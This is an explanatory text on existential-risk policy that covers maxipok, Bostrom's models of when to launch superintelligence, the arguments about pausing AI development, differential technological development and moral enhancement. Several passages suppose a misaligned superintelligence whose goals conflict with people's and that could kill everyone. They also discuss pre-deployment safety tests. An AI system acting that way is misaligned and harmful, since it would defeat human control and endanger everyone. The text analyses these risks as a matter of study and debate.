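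Anyone who follows Jonas in giving more weight to bad predictions will find it hard to judge credibility fairly. Critics object that systematically discounting reassuring evidence distorts people's picture of the world. One reply is that scientists seek truth while regulators seek to reduce harm, so the two may use different standards of evidence. It is safer still to estimate the risk honestly and be cautious in deciding how to respond, just as a homeowner can insure against fire without exaggerating the chance of one.

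People can also work out how much a precaution must reduce a risk to be worthwhile. If a disaster would cost $100 trillion, a $1 billion precaution pays for itself by lowering the probability by more than 1 in 100,000. A $1 trillion precaution has to lower it by more than 1 percentage point. Cheap measures therefore need much less evidence to justify them than expensive ones.

This calculation rules out far fewer precautions if the disaster is extinction and people count every possible future life, because the loss may then be so large that almost any expense is justified. The objection that small probabilities can justify anything is strongest against reasoning that counts all those possible lives, and weaker against precautions that are worth their cost to people already alive.

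### Maxipok

Bostrom accepts that the stakes are large. His own rule, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He proposed it in 2002 as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole. He did not mean it to be absolute, because he recognised other moral aims. He mainly wanted to shift effort from projects that make donors feel good to projects that make humanity safer.

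Maxipok is different from maximin. Bostrom pointed out that no choice can eliminate the risk of extinction, since some unstoppable physical catastrophe might already be approaching from a distant galaxy. Every option therefore has the same worst case. Someone who followed maximin would act as if the end were coming, so "we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Someone following maxipok would instead choose a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe over a 2 per cent chance.

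*Beyond Existential Risk* challenges the rule by dividing the benefit of an action into two parts. Let *p* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take no special action, and *k* the average value of the future if they avoid it. Let *p′* and *k′* be the same quantities after the action, and count a catastrophe as zero. The total gain is then:

(*p′* − *p*) × *k* + *p′* × (*k′* − *k*)

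The first part is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit or harm of changing the futures in which humanity survives. In the paper's example of an authoritarian world government, *p* rises from 0.99 to 1 and *k* falls from 100 to 95. The first part is then +1 and the second is −5, for a total of −4, but maxipok includes only the first.

The rule would still be safe if the second part were always negligible. That would be the case if almost all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption *Dichotomy*. Bostrom himself had written that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously from bad to good.

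A reasonably good civilisation might never get close to the best, although one defence of Dichotomy is that any such civilisation will keep improving until it does. An immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. Greater wealth might not help either, because people who have satisfied their own needs may spend the rest on misguided ideals, such as building more and more temples to a favourite god.

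Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has a ceiling. A hundred billion happy, free people on a restored Earth may seem close to perfect, and most surviving civilisations might achieve something that good. For this to support Dichotomy, the ceiling must be low enough for most of them to reach but high enough that humanity is not already near it. A similar limit on badness also seems implausible, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse. Surviving futures could then differ enormously in how bad they were.

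The best use of resources may also be so much better than all the others that only futures devoted to it have much value. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as the next. That is far short of the thousandfold difference in *Beyond Existential Risk*'s definition, and the paper takes no position on whether a difference that large exists.

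Even if it does, several groups could divide the future between them. If those with good values controlled 30 per cent of the resources, the future would have roughly 30 per cent of its possible value, which is neither a catastrophe nor close to the best. A small change in their share would then matter a great deal. This seems the most convincing objection to Dichotomy, because it requires only that people continue to disagree and that no single group takes all the resources.

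A defender of maxipok can answer that such changes won't last, because a bad government may fall in a century, whereas extinction is permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that advanced AI or a permanent world government might soon fix values and institutions in place indefinitely. Such permanence is possible but speculative, and the benefits of reducing extinction risk don't depend on it.

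The critique therefore shows that maxipok is not a complete guide, but it does much less to weaken the case for precaution. It extends the worry about irreversible mistakes from extinction to laws and institutions that nobody can later change. The same reasoning counts against any precaution that future generations could not undo, even one that reduced their risk of extinction.

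## How long a delay is worth its cost

While a technology is delayed, patients die of diseases it might have cured, and dangers it might have removed remain. A delay is worth these losses only if people use the time to improve the technology's safety faster than the losses build up.

### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a danger a *state risk* if it grows with the time people spend in some condition. A civilisation that can't deflect asteroids faces about twice the risk over two centuries as over one. People run a *step risk* once, when they make a transition, and its size depends more on how well they prepare than on how fast they move. Bostrom pointed out that running across a minefield at twice the speed doesn't halve the danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) notes that Toby Ord calls a step risk a *transition risk*.

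State risks are a reason to hurry because people are exposed to them for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, whereas step risks come from a transition that people can prepare for. Launching superintelligence is a step that could go fatally wrong, but a successful launch might end several state risks, such as the nuclear standoff. A civilisation that already has weapons it can't manage reliably remains in danger throughout a delay, so the gap between capability and wisdom isn't always a reason to wait.

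On the impersonal view, which also counts people who may come to exist, a very long delay can be acceptable. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so ten million years is less than 1 per cent of the time available. But this comparison leaves out state risks. If some other disaster had a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity each year, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten million years. Bostrom's figure shows how little lateness matters on the impersonal view, but a civilisation that waited that long would probably not survive to benefit.

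### A simple model of waiting

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability P0, and that safety work lowers this risk at a steady proportional rate *k*. After *t* years the launch risk is

P(t) = P0 × e^(−kt)

Let *m* be the background hazard, the yearly rate at which other causes remove whoever is waiting. The chance of lasting until the launch and then surviving it is

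S(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − P(t))

Waiting makes the launch safer but lowers the chance of being there for it. Setting the derivative of S to zero shows that the best time to launch is when P has fallen to *m*/(*m* + *k*).

Suppose P0 is 0.5 and *k* is 0.2, so that the risk falls by about 18 per cent a year. The value of *k* is invented. A P0 of 0.5 is high but has serious defenders, including the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whose *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent.

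The right value of *m* depends on whose survival counts. For people already alive, the main hazard is ordinary death. If they have 40 years left on average, *m* is 0.025, and the best wait is about 7.5 years. On the impersonal view, humanity's survival counts rather than any individual's, so *m* covers only existential catastrophes from other causes. If that hazard is 0.001 a year, the best wait is about 23 years.

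| Launch | Chance that a person alive today survives to benefit | Chance that humanity survives to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| After 7.5 years | 74 per cent | 88 per cent |
| After 23 years | 56 per cent | 97 per cent |

Two people who agree on every fact can therefore disagree by fifteen years about when to launch. The disagreement grows if safety improves slowly. When *k* is 0.02, someone who cares only about people now alive should launch at once, because those people would die faster than the odds improved, while someone who cares about humanity's whole future should wait about 118 years.

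Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises a general rule that Binder had already found. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. In the illustration, the first year of waiting raises the chance of a safe launch from 50 to 59 per cent, a relative gain of 18 per cent, against a loss of 2.5 per cent. After 7.5 years, another year would raise the chance from 88.9 to 90.9 per cent, a relative gain of 2.3 per cent, which is less than the 2.5 per cent lost by waiting.

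Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also observed that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a careful laboratory would launch once its system's risk fell to 0.5 per cent, and a selfish one once its system's risk fell to 11 per cent. If the selfish laboratory's system is still at 30 per cent and a shared technique cuts this to 10 per cent, that laboratory might launch first.

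### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's 2026 paper applies this kind of reasoning to people who already exist. The people it argues against include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone and want a worldwide ban. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom answers that, unlike a player who declines to pull the trigger, people who decline superintelligence are not safe, because 170,000 of them die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

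Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has perhaps months to live, and the risk of a fatal attack rises over time. Surgery might kill the patient immediately or give them many healthy years. The patient can reasonably wait for a better surgeon, but not forever. Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing, and perhaps to help states avoid war.

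The comparison is fair to the individual patient, but a patient who dies in surgery usually leaves other people behind, while a failed launch would leave nobody. Throughout the paper, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and on that view the difference doesn't matter. He defers the impersonal view to later work, along with what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

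In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is dismayed that Bostrom, who has done so much to direct attention to future generations, has now left them out of his model. Häggström regards the restriction as a kind of deniability clause, which lets Bostrom disown a reckless policy after giving others the calculations to support it. He adds that the model counts people's wellbeing but neglects most of their other preferences, such as the wish many have for humanity to continue after they die. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

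Häggström's other objection concerns consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, but Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss asking anyone. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for a solid majority. Requiring such consent fits the surgery analogy better than Bostrom's own use of it does. It is less clear how anyone would hold the vote, or what the majority would owe to the people it outvoted, some of whom would be dying of curable diseases.

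Bostrom answered similar criticism from readers online. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought its implications were worth working out because it might be one part of a more complicated moral outlook. He had done the same in earlier papers for the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments make decisions. One critic pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that they spend much more on benefits for the present population, and often leave their successors in debt.

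Studying one moral view at a time is reasonable, provided that the conclusions are stated as conditional on that view. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does this inconsistently. In the version on his website, he writes that "it becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while in the version posted for discussion he writes "plausible" instead of "clear". In both versions, he says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

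### Where the 97 per cent comes from

The paper's most quoted number comes from a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

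(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The inequality holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent at the same quality of life and 67 per cent if life were twice as good. The calculation also compares launching today only with never launching, so it is not an argument against waiting five years. Bostrom told one critic that he had not meant it to show that a risk of up to 97 per cent was acceptable.

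That critic had noticed an awkward consequence of a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of extinction stand for the expected share of the population that dies. This makes a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom answered that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances, which gives them a reason to treat the cases differently. But the critic made the good point in reply that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble worse, because the massacre would leave survivors who could rebuild.

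Other readers objected that death isn't the worst possible outcome. The people who control a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and medicine that could prolong a good life could also prolong a terrible one. If half of all failed launches led to lives as bad as the hoped-for lives are good, the limit would fall from 97 to about 65 per cent. Bostrom argues, on the other side, that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with people's own) wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. There is no reliable estimate of how likely either possibility is.

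### Optimal delays

Bostrom then lets the launch risk fall over time. His formula is almost the same as the one in the simple model above, except that it also includes the small death rate after a successful launch and the years people live beforehand. With P0 at 0.5, *k* at 0.2 and *m* at 0.025, it gives a wait of 7.7 years instead of 7.5. These are some of his results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch risk today: 5 per cent | 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 95 per cent |
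|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now |
| 1 per cent | now | now | now | 31 years |
| 10 per cent | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50 per cent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90 per cent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, apparently because it repeats the neighbouring entry. The formula gives 31.)

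The longest delays make sense when safety improves at a moderate or slow pace. If it improves very fast, the safety work is soon done. If it improves very slowly, waiting gains little, and people might as well take the risk while they are still alive to benefit.

"Now" in the table can mean launching while the risk is very high. Even after an optimal wait, the remaining risk can be large. If it starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch for existing people is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. Suppose those people had a modest concern for future generations and would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for them. They could then wait about 22 years, more than twice as long, by which time the risk would be down to 16 per cent.

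The results also depend on *discounting*, the practice of giving less weight to benefits the later they arrive. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years count for only about 33, and 40 years count for about 18. The limit in the choice between now and never drops from 97 to 44 per cent. People who discount the future gain less from centuries of extra life but still have a great deal to lose this year, so they should usually wait longer. The effect reverses if life after the launch would be much better than life now, because they want the improvement sooner.

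Bostrom also allows for the fact that a tenth extra century is probably worth less to someone than the first. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. He concludes that none of these adjustments overturns the basic pattern of short delays. For a launch risk of 50 per cent, that is true when safety improves quickly but not when it improves slowly:

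| Assumptions | Risk falls 50 per cent a year | Risk falls 1 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 3.9 years | now |
| With 3 per cent discounting | 3.9 years | 29 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | 3.2 years | now |
| And extra years worth progressively less | 3.6 years | 4.4 years |

A government that knew safety research was going well could use the first column without settling any deep questions about value. In the second column, a reasonable change of assumption can change the answer from launching today to leaving the decision to the next generation. Nobody has measured how fast the risk is falling, and people who think wisdom grows slowly have the most reason to expect the second column to apply.

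People's interests also differ in ways the average hides. In the simple model, someone with six years left to live should want to launch after about six months, and someone with sixty years left should want to wait about nine years. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should shorten the delay. He expects grandparents' concern for their grandchildren and grandchildren's concern for their grandparents to roughly cancel out.

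Better medicine could justify a longer delay, even if it came without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that treatments will cut deaths from age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Fewer people would then die of that decline during a 50-year wait than during a ten-year wait at present, and the extra time could bring the launch risk down to a very low level. One reader complained that Bostrom treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Others asked about cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom replied that progress in either field would lengthen the best delay, but that few people choose cryonics and research on ageing has been slow.

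The reader's complaint seems justified. The case for hurrying depends on the claim that only superintelligence can save people alive now from dying of old age. AI systems well short of superintelligence might help find another way, and so might ordinary research. If there is a fair chance of that in the next few decades, the surgery analogy should include a second treatment that is slower and less certain to work but carries no risk of killing all the patients at once.

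### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, safety improves at a constant rate and superintelligence is ready to launch. Bostrom's more elaborate model divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until somebody can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having the system and deploying it widely.

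Bostrom expects safety to improve only moderately in Phase 1, before the real system exists, because researchers must work on weaker predecessors and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have the system, they can test it under controlled conditions, adjust it and use it to help with the research. He calls this a "safety windfall". He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress and several years of slower progress. After that, further gains come very slowly because researchers have already solved the easier problems.

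An invented example shows why this favours a late pause. Suppose the launch risk is 40 per cent, and a year's research cuts it by 10 per cent in Phase 1, before AGI exists, but by 70 per cent in Phase 2, just afterwards. A year's pause would then lower the risk to 36 per cent in Phase 1 or 12 per cent in Phase 2. The later pause reduces the risk seven times as much, with the same number of deaths from other causes.

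Across a wide range of assumptions, the best pause in Phase 2 lasts from a few months to a few years. Bostrom also finds that in many of his scenarios, people should speed up Phase 1 if they can, to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. He sums up these results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where AGI would normally take five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

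The two halves of that phrase have different justifications. If the windfall is real, the late pause makes sense on almost any moral view. Speeding up Phase 1 makes sense mainly because people are dying in the meantime. Someone who takes the impersonal view and thinks the background risk is low has little reason to hurry, because the windfall will still be there if AGI arrives ten years later. They would also want the slower gains of Phase 1.

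Bostrom also assumes in the model that the system isn't yet dangerous during Phase 2. He acknowledges, however, that the world may become less safe as AGI approaches, through new biological weapons, swarms of drones or a war over who controls the technology. This added danger would shorten the best pause, though doubling the ordinary death rate has a fairly modest effect.

In the last version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is when Phase 2 begins. The risk might be anything from 1 to 99 per cent, and researchers learn about it from tests. They run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk. A system with a 95 per cent risk almost always fails. But if the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with a 10 per cent risk would pass three in a row 73 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per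 cent risk would do so 51 per cent of the time, so the tests hardly distinguish them.

Even tests this crude are useful, because people can launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures instead of choosing a date in advance. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. Acting on them requires both insight and coordination. A company may believe a failed test and still launch if it expects a rival to launch the following month.

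### How a pause can do harm

A model with one decision-maker leaves out what happens when many actors try to arrange a delay. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways such an attempt could backfire. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and leave people unwilling to pause when it matters. Research may move to less careful developers or countries, or from civilian laboratories to military ones if governments exempt national security. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving while training of new models stops, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. Enforcement may require a system of control that outlives its purpose.

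Some critics thought these were mostly arguments against bad versions of a pause. One reader granted that a pause in 2023 might have come too early but doubted that the same was true in 2026. The critics seem right about several items on the list. An agreement with inspectors, for example, is less likely to drive research underground. But the people arranging a pause can't count on getting the good version.

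A pause could also become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. When the launch date arrives, the people in charge are healthy enough to prefer waiting another few years, and their successors may feel the same way. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) suggests that a pause could become permanent for economic reasons, because rapid AI progress depends on heavy investment and would be hard to restart once the pause had frightened investors away.

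If that is correct, people can't assume they could reverse a pause in AI. But a stall lasting decades would be far worse for people alive now than for humanity as a whole. Hardware would keep improving, and wolajacy accepts that better hardware drives progress in the long run. On the impersonal view, the serious danger is that humanity never resumes AI development and stagnates permanently.

The 2026 paper doesn't withdraw Bostrom's older claim that humanity's power exceeds its wisdom. Many of the failures he lists are failures of judgement or coordination, which he assumes are likely, but he now uses human shortcomings mainly as a reason to distrust attempts at delay. Bostrom (2003) had already considered whether people should hasten superintelligence or hold it back in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he also insisted that its designers give it human-friendly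 motives.

Bostrom is most comfortable with a single leading developer pausing and using up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no treaty or regulator, and it ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it brings more risk of bureaucracy, military secrecy and an indefinite ban. An international prohibition with good inspection would close some loopholes, but if it became permanent, development could not continue anywhere. He sees more promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period.

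A pause by the leading developer alone requires the least coordination, but it can last only as long as that developer's lead. Bostrom judged in 2026 that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months. A pause that short might cover the first burst of safety progress in his model, but probably not the year of fast progress he expects to follow.

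## Changing the order of inventions and improving judgement

A developer with a lead of a few months can't hold back a technology for long, and governments may not manage it either. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom suggested that people who can't stop a dangerous invention may still be able to influence what gets invented before it. He called this *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

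Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, goes through Bostrom's original passage almost line by line. Bostrom argued that in a world of many independent powers, nobody could perfectly enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do little harm, but not for destructive robots that copy themselves in the wild, where one violation could be fatal. Bostrom therefore wanted defences in place before many powers could build such robots. In biology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors developed ahead of weapons.

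Nielsen thinks this gives up on bans too quickly. Locks on a house won't stop a determined burglar, but the owner is still better off with them. Even without a formal ban, public opposition seems to have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop.

### If everything gets invented anyway

A common objection is that someone will eventually build whatever can be built. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, discusses Bostrom's version, the *technology completion conjecture*. It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

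Bostrom points out that even if that is true, the timing of inventions can still change. Ideally the protection arrives before the threat. If it can't, a shorter interval between them leaves less time for something to go wrong, and luck or stopgap measures may be enough to get people through it. Delay can also mean that a dangerous technology arrives when society is better able to handle it.

Suppose a weapon will arrive in 20 years and the defence against it in 30, with a 3 per cent chance of disaster in each year between. Civilisation then has a 74 per cent chance of avoiding disaster before the defence arrives. If funders bring the defence forward by four years and regulators delay the weapon by four, the interval shrinks to two years and the chance rises to 94 per cent, although both inventions still arrive.

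Sandberg, for example, sees no strong reason why people had to invent long-range sea travel before vaccines. Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox in 1549, and the practice may be several centuries older. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the huge epidemics that broke out after European ships reached the Americas.

Bostrom advises researchers to avoid laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make weapons material easier to produce. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for that risk, and would prefer enrichment to become harder. He also wants people to think carefully before speeding up DNA synthesis machines, and to put more effort into monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes.

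In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea for research funders and regulators. Funders and regulators usually judge one technology at a time, and Sandbrink and colleagues recommend that they look across a whole portfolio for technologies that reduce one another's risks. Some make the risky technology safer, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station. Others protect people from its effects or replace it, as solar power can replace coal.

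Solar power is the most encouraging case. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it to roughly a tenth. Early buyers paid a lot for electricity that was cheaper from coal, but their purchases helped make solar power competitive. The first version of *Differential technology development* claimed that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, and the case of coal supports that claim. The 2023 revision is more modest about the approach as a whole, describing it as one way to generate options that people should then weigh more broadly.

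Vitalik Buterin's 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism* adds a political condition to the idea. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants faster progress on things that let people protect themselves, such as clean indoor air and secure software, without a central authority that decides whom to protect. He calls this *d/acc*, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Bostrom's 2002 list of risk-reducing technologies included surveillance, which fits d/acc poorly.

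### Telling protection from threat

Nielsen has heard well-informed people say that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others say that they are obviously offensive. He gives several examples of this difficulty:

| Technology | How it could protect people | How it could endanger them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces that can survive an attack | They deter the attack | They can devastate another country |
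| Missile shield | It stops incoming missiles | Its owner can strike first with less fear of retaliation |
| Brain-computer interface | It may help people keep up with advanced AI | Companies or governments could use it to control people |
| Vaccine | It prevents disease | An attacker with immune troops could spread the disease |
| Geoengineering | It may limit climate change | It may disrupt the Indian monsoon |

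Nielsen thinks vaccines and aircraft safety engineering are clearly protective on balance. The effects of the other technologies in the table depend largely on who owns them and what the owner intends. A funder who labels a project "defensive" at the start and never checks again could easily make things worse, so he recommends regular independent reviews.

Bostrom's own 2002 list shows how hard it is to choose which technologies to speed up. He included superintelligence, partly because he thought it would shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of destructive nanomachines and the defences against them. Nielsen objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, though he finds it plausible that protective research will eventually need it.

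Experts on weapons have made worse mistakes. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

Sandberg still thinks people can sometimes predict a technology's effects well enough to act. Prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Cryptographers know that a large quantum computer could break most of the encryption in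 use, so they have been developing replacements before such a machine exists.

A deeper objection, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) attributes to von Neumann, is that the parts of technology are so intertwined that people could suppress the bad ones only by stopping all progress. He noted that attempts to separate secret military science from open science had worked for perhaps five years at a time. This is a strong argument against any plan that depends on separating the two permanently, but researchers might need only five years to finish a vaccine.

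The record of bans is also mixed. Sandberg finds that they can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them in battle. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the same decade and largely failed, because code crosses borders easily. The weapons Bostrom worries about most are cheap and easy to copy, which makes them more like encryption than a uranium plant.

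Speeding up protection needs less agreement than stopping a threat. Suppose ten laboratories could each start a dangerous project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 per cent. This problem is called the *unilateralist's curse*. Now suppose ten funders independently consider a valuable protective project, and each has only a 10 per cent chance of recognising its value. The chance that at least one supports it is also 65 per cent, so here independent decisions help. But a harmful project that looks protective also needs only one supporter.

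### Who pays for protection

Companies often make their products safer without anyone telling them to. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the aircraft's first year, and sales never recovered. Other manufacturers studied what had gone wrong and built much safer aircraft. Nielsen calls this a *safety loop* and finds that it works best when customers bear a risk themselves and can see it clearly.

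Refrigerators show how the loop can fail. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons. That solved the customers' problem but damaged the ozone layer, a harm so slow and widely shared that no buyer had much reason to pay to avoid it. Fixing this took a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, eventually supported it. The company had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and was well placed to sell them. A protective technology can therefore make regulation easier to pass, because whoever sells the technology stands to profit.

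*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) proposes *coceleration*, which means speeding up safety along with capability, including safety that markets don't reward. One of the tools it suggests is a danger tax, which charges sellers for the harm their products may do to other people. Suppose a machine earns its maker $1 million but has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that costs others $50 billion. The expected harm is $5 million, so a tax of that amount would make the machine unprofitable. The tax on a version with a tenth of the risk would be only $500,000, so that version could still be worth selling.

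Setting the tax requires knowing how likely harm is. A power station's carbon dioxide emissions are easy to measure, but the Obama administration valued the damage from a tonne at roughly $50, the Trump administration at less than $10 and the Biden administration at more than $200. Nielsen concedes that the dangers of AI would be much harder to price, that the tax would penalise harmless users, and that the industry would fight it. He suggests starting with narrow taxes, such as one on security vulnerabilities. He is also interested in new ways to fund public goods, such as contracts that pay backers a bonus if a project fails to attract enough support.

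A funding scheme doesn't help if there is no adequate defence to fund. Bostrom accepts that differential technological development doesn't by itself solve long-lasting vulnerabilities, in which protection is much harder to develop than the weapon or never catches up. If the defence in the earlier example never arrives, the 3 per cent annual risk continues, and disaster becomes more likely than not within 23 years of the weapon's invention. Delaying the weapon by four years postpones that risk by four years.

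Slowing a dangerous technology can backfire if protective research makes little progress in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules that slow AI development to limit its risk. When safety research was a quarter as productive as in the model's standard estimate, a ceiling on risk raised the overall chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, because the danger, though lower, lasted many more months. The size and even the direction of the effect depend on technical assumptions about how to scale the danger. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) supports slower expansion because it gives researchers and legislators time to reduce the harm, which may get harder as use spreads.

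### Wisdom that also speeds up invention

Where no defence is available, people have to rely on judgement and cooperation. In 2012 the AI risk researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed *differential intellectual progress*, which prioritises ideas that reduce risk over ideas that increase it. In AI, work on safety and the philosophical questions behind it would advance faster than work on making systems more capable. Brian Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk applies the idea to society as a whole. It favours philosophical reflection, the social sciences and institutions for cooperation, and also lists forecasting tournaments and prediction markets as possibilities.

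Unfortunately, most things that make people wiser also make them better at inventing. Good forecasts could help a health ministry prepare for an epidemic, but could also help a weapons laboratory choose its next project. Tomasik acknowledges that general education speeds up technology as well as wisdom, and that better public forecasting might do the same.

An invented example shows when a gain in wisdom is worth having. Suppose a dangerous technology is 40 years away, society needs 100 points of wisdom to manage it, and wisdom grows from zero by 2 points a year. Society will have 80 points when the technology arrives. A reform then raises the growth of wisdom by a quarter, to 2.5 points a year:

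| Effect of the reform on invention | Technology arrives after | Wisdom by then | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 years | 100 | 0 |
| 10 per cent faster | 36.4 years | 91 | 9 |
| 25 per cent faster | 32 years | 80 | 20 |
| 50 per cent faster | 26.7 years | 67 | 33 |

The reform narrows the gap only if it speeds up wisdom by a larger proportion than it speeds up invention. If both grow a quarter faster, society reaches the danger eight years sooner and no better prepared. Nobody can measure wisdom in points, but anyone who recommends better schools or cleverer institutions as protection against catastrophe has to guess how much they would speed up wisdom relative to invention.

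Tomasik responds by looking for improvements that increase wisdom more than technological capability. He would rather encourage a student to combine physics with philosophy than to study electrical engineering. He also warns against making only some people more reflective. If everyone except the fastest developers slows down to think, careful people will have less influence over the result.

Improving coordination between states may be safer than improving reasoning. A new cold war would probably slow economic growth but speed up research on technologies with military uses. Keeping the peace could therefore slow the most dangerous inventions while building trust. This isn't certain, because peacetime prosperity might allow more countries to join an arms race.

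### Changing motives

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that making people more intelligent would speed up science and put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012) they added that human moral psychology evolved in small groups, so people care mostly about those close to them and about the near future. They concluded that humanity needs *moral enhancement*, meaning stronger altruism and a stronger sense of justice. They expected education to help, but also wanted research into drugs and other biological methods.

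The best-known criticism came from the philosopher John Harris, who argued that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong. On this view, someone whose brain chemistry rules out cruelty isn't choosing to be kind. Persson and Savulescu replied that naturally sympathetic people still act freely, and that a treatment could make others more like them. Their reply seems right for a mild treatment but is less convincing for one strong enough to stop a determined terrorist.

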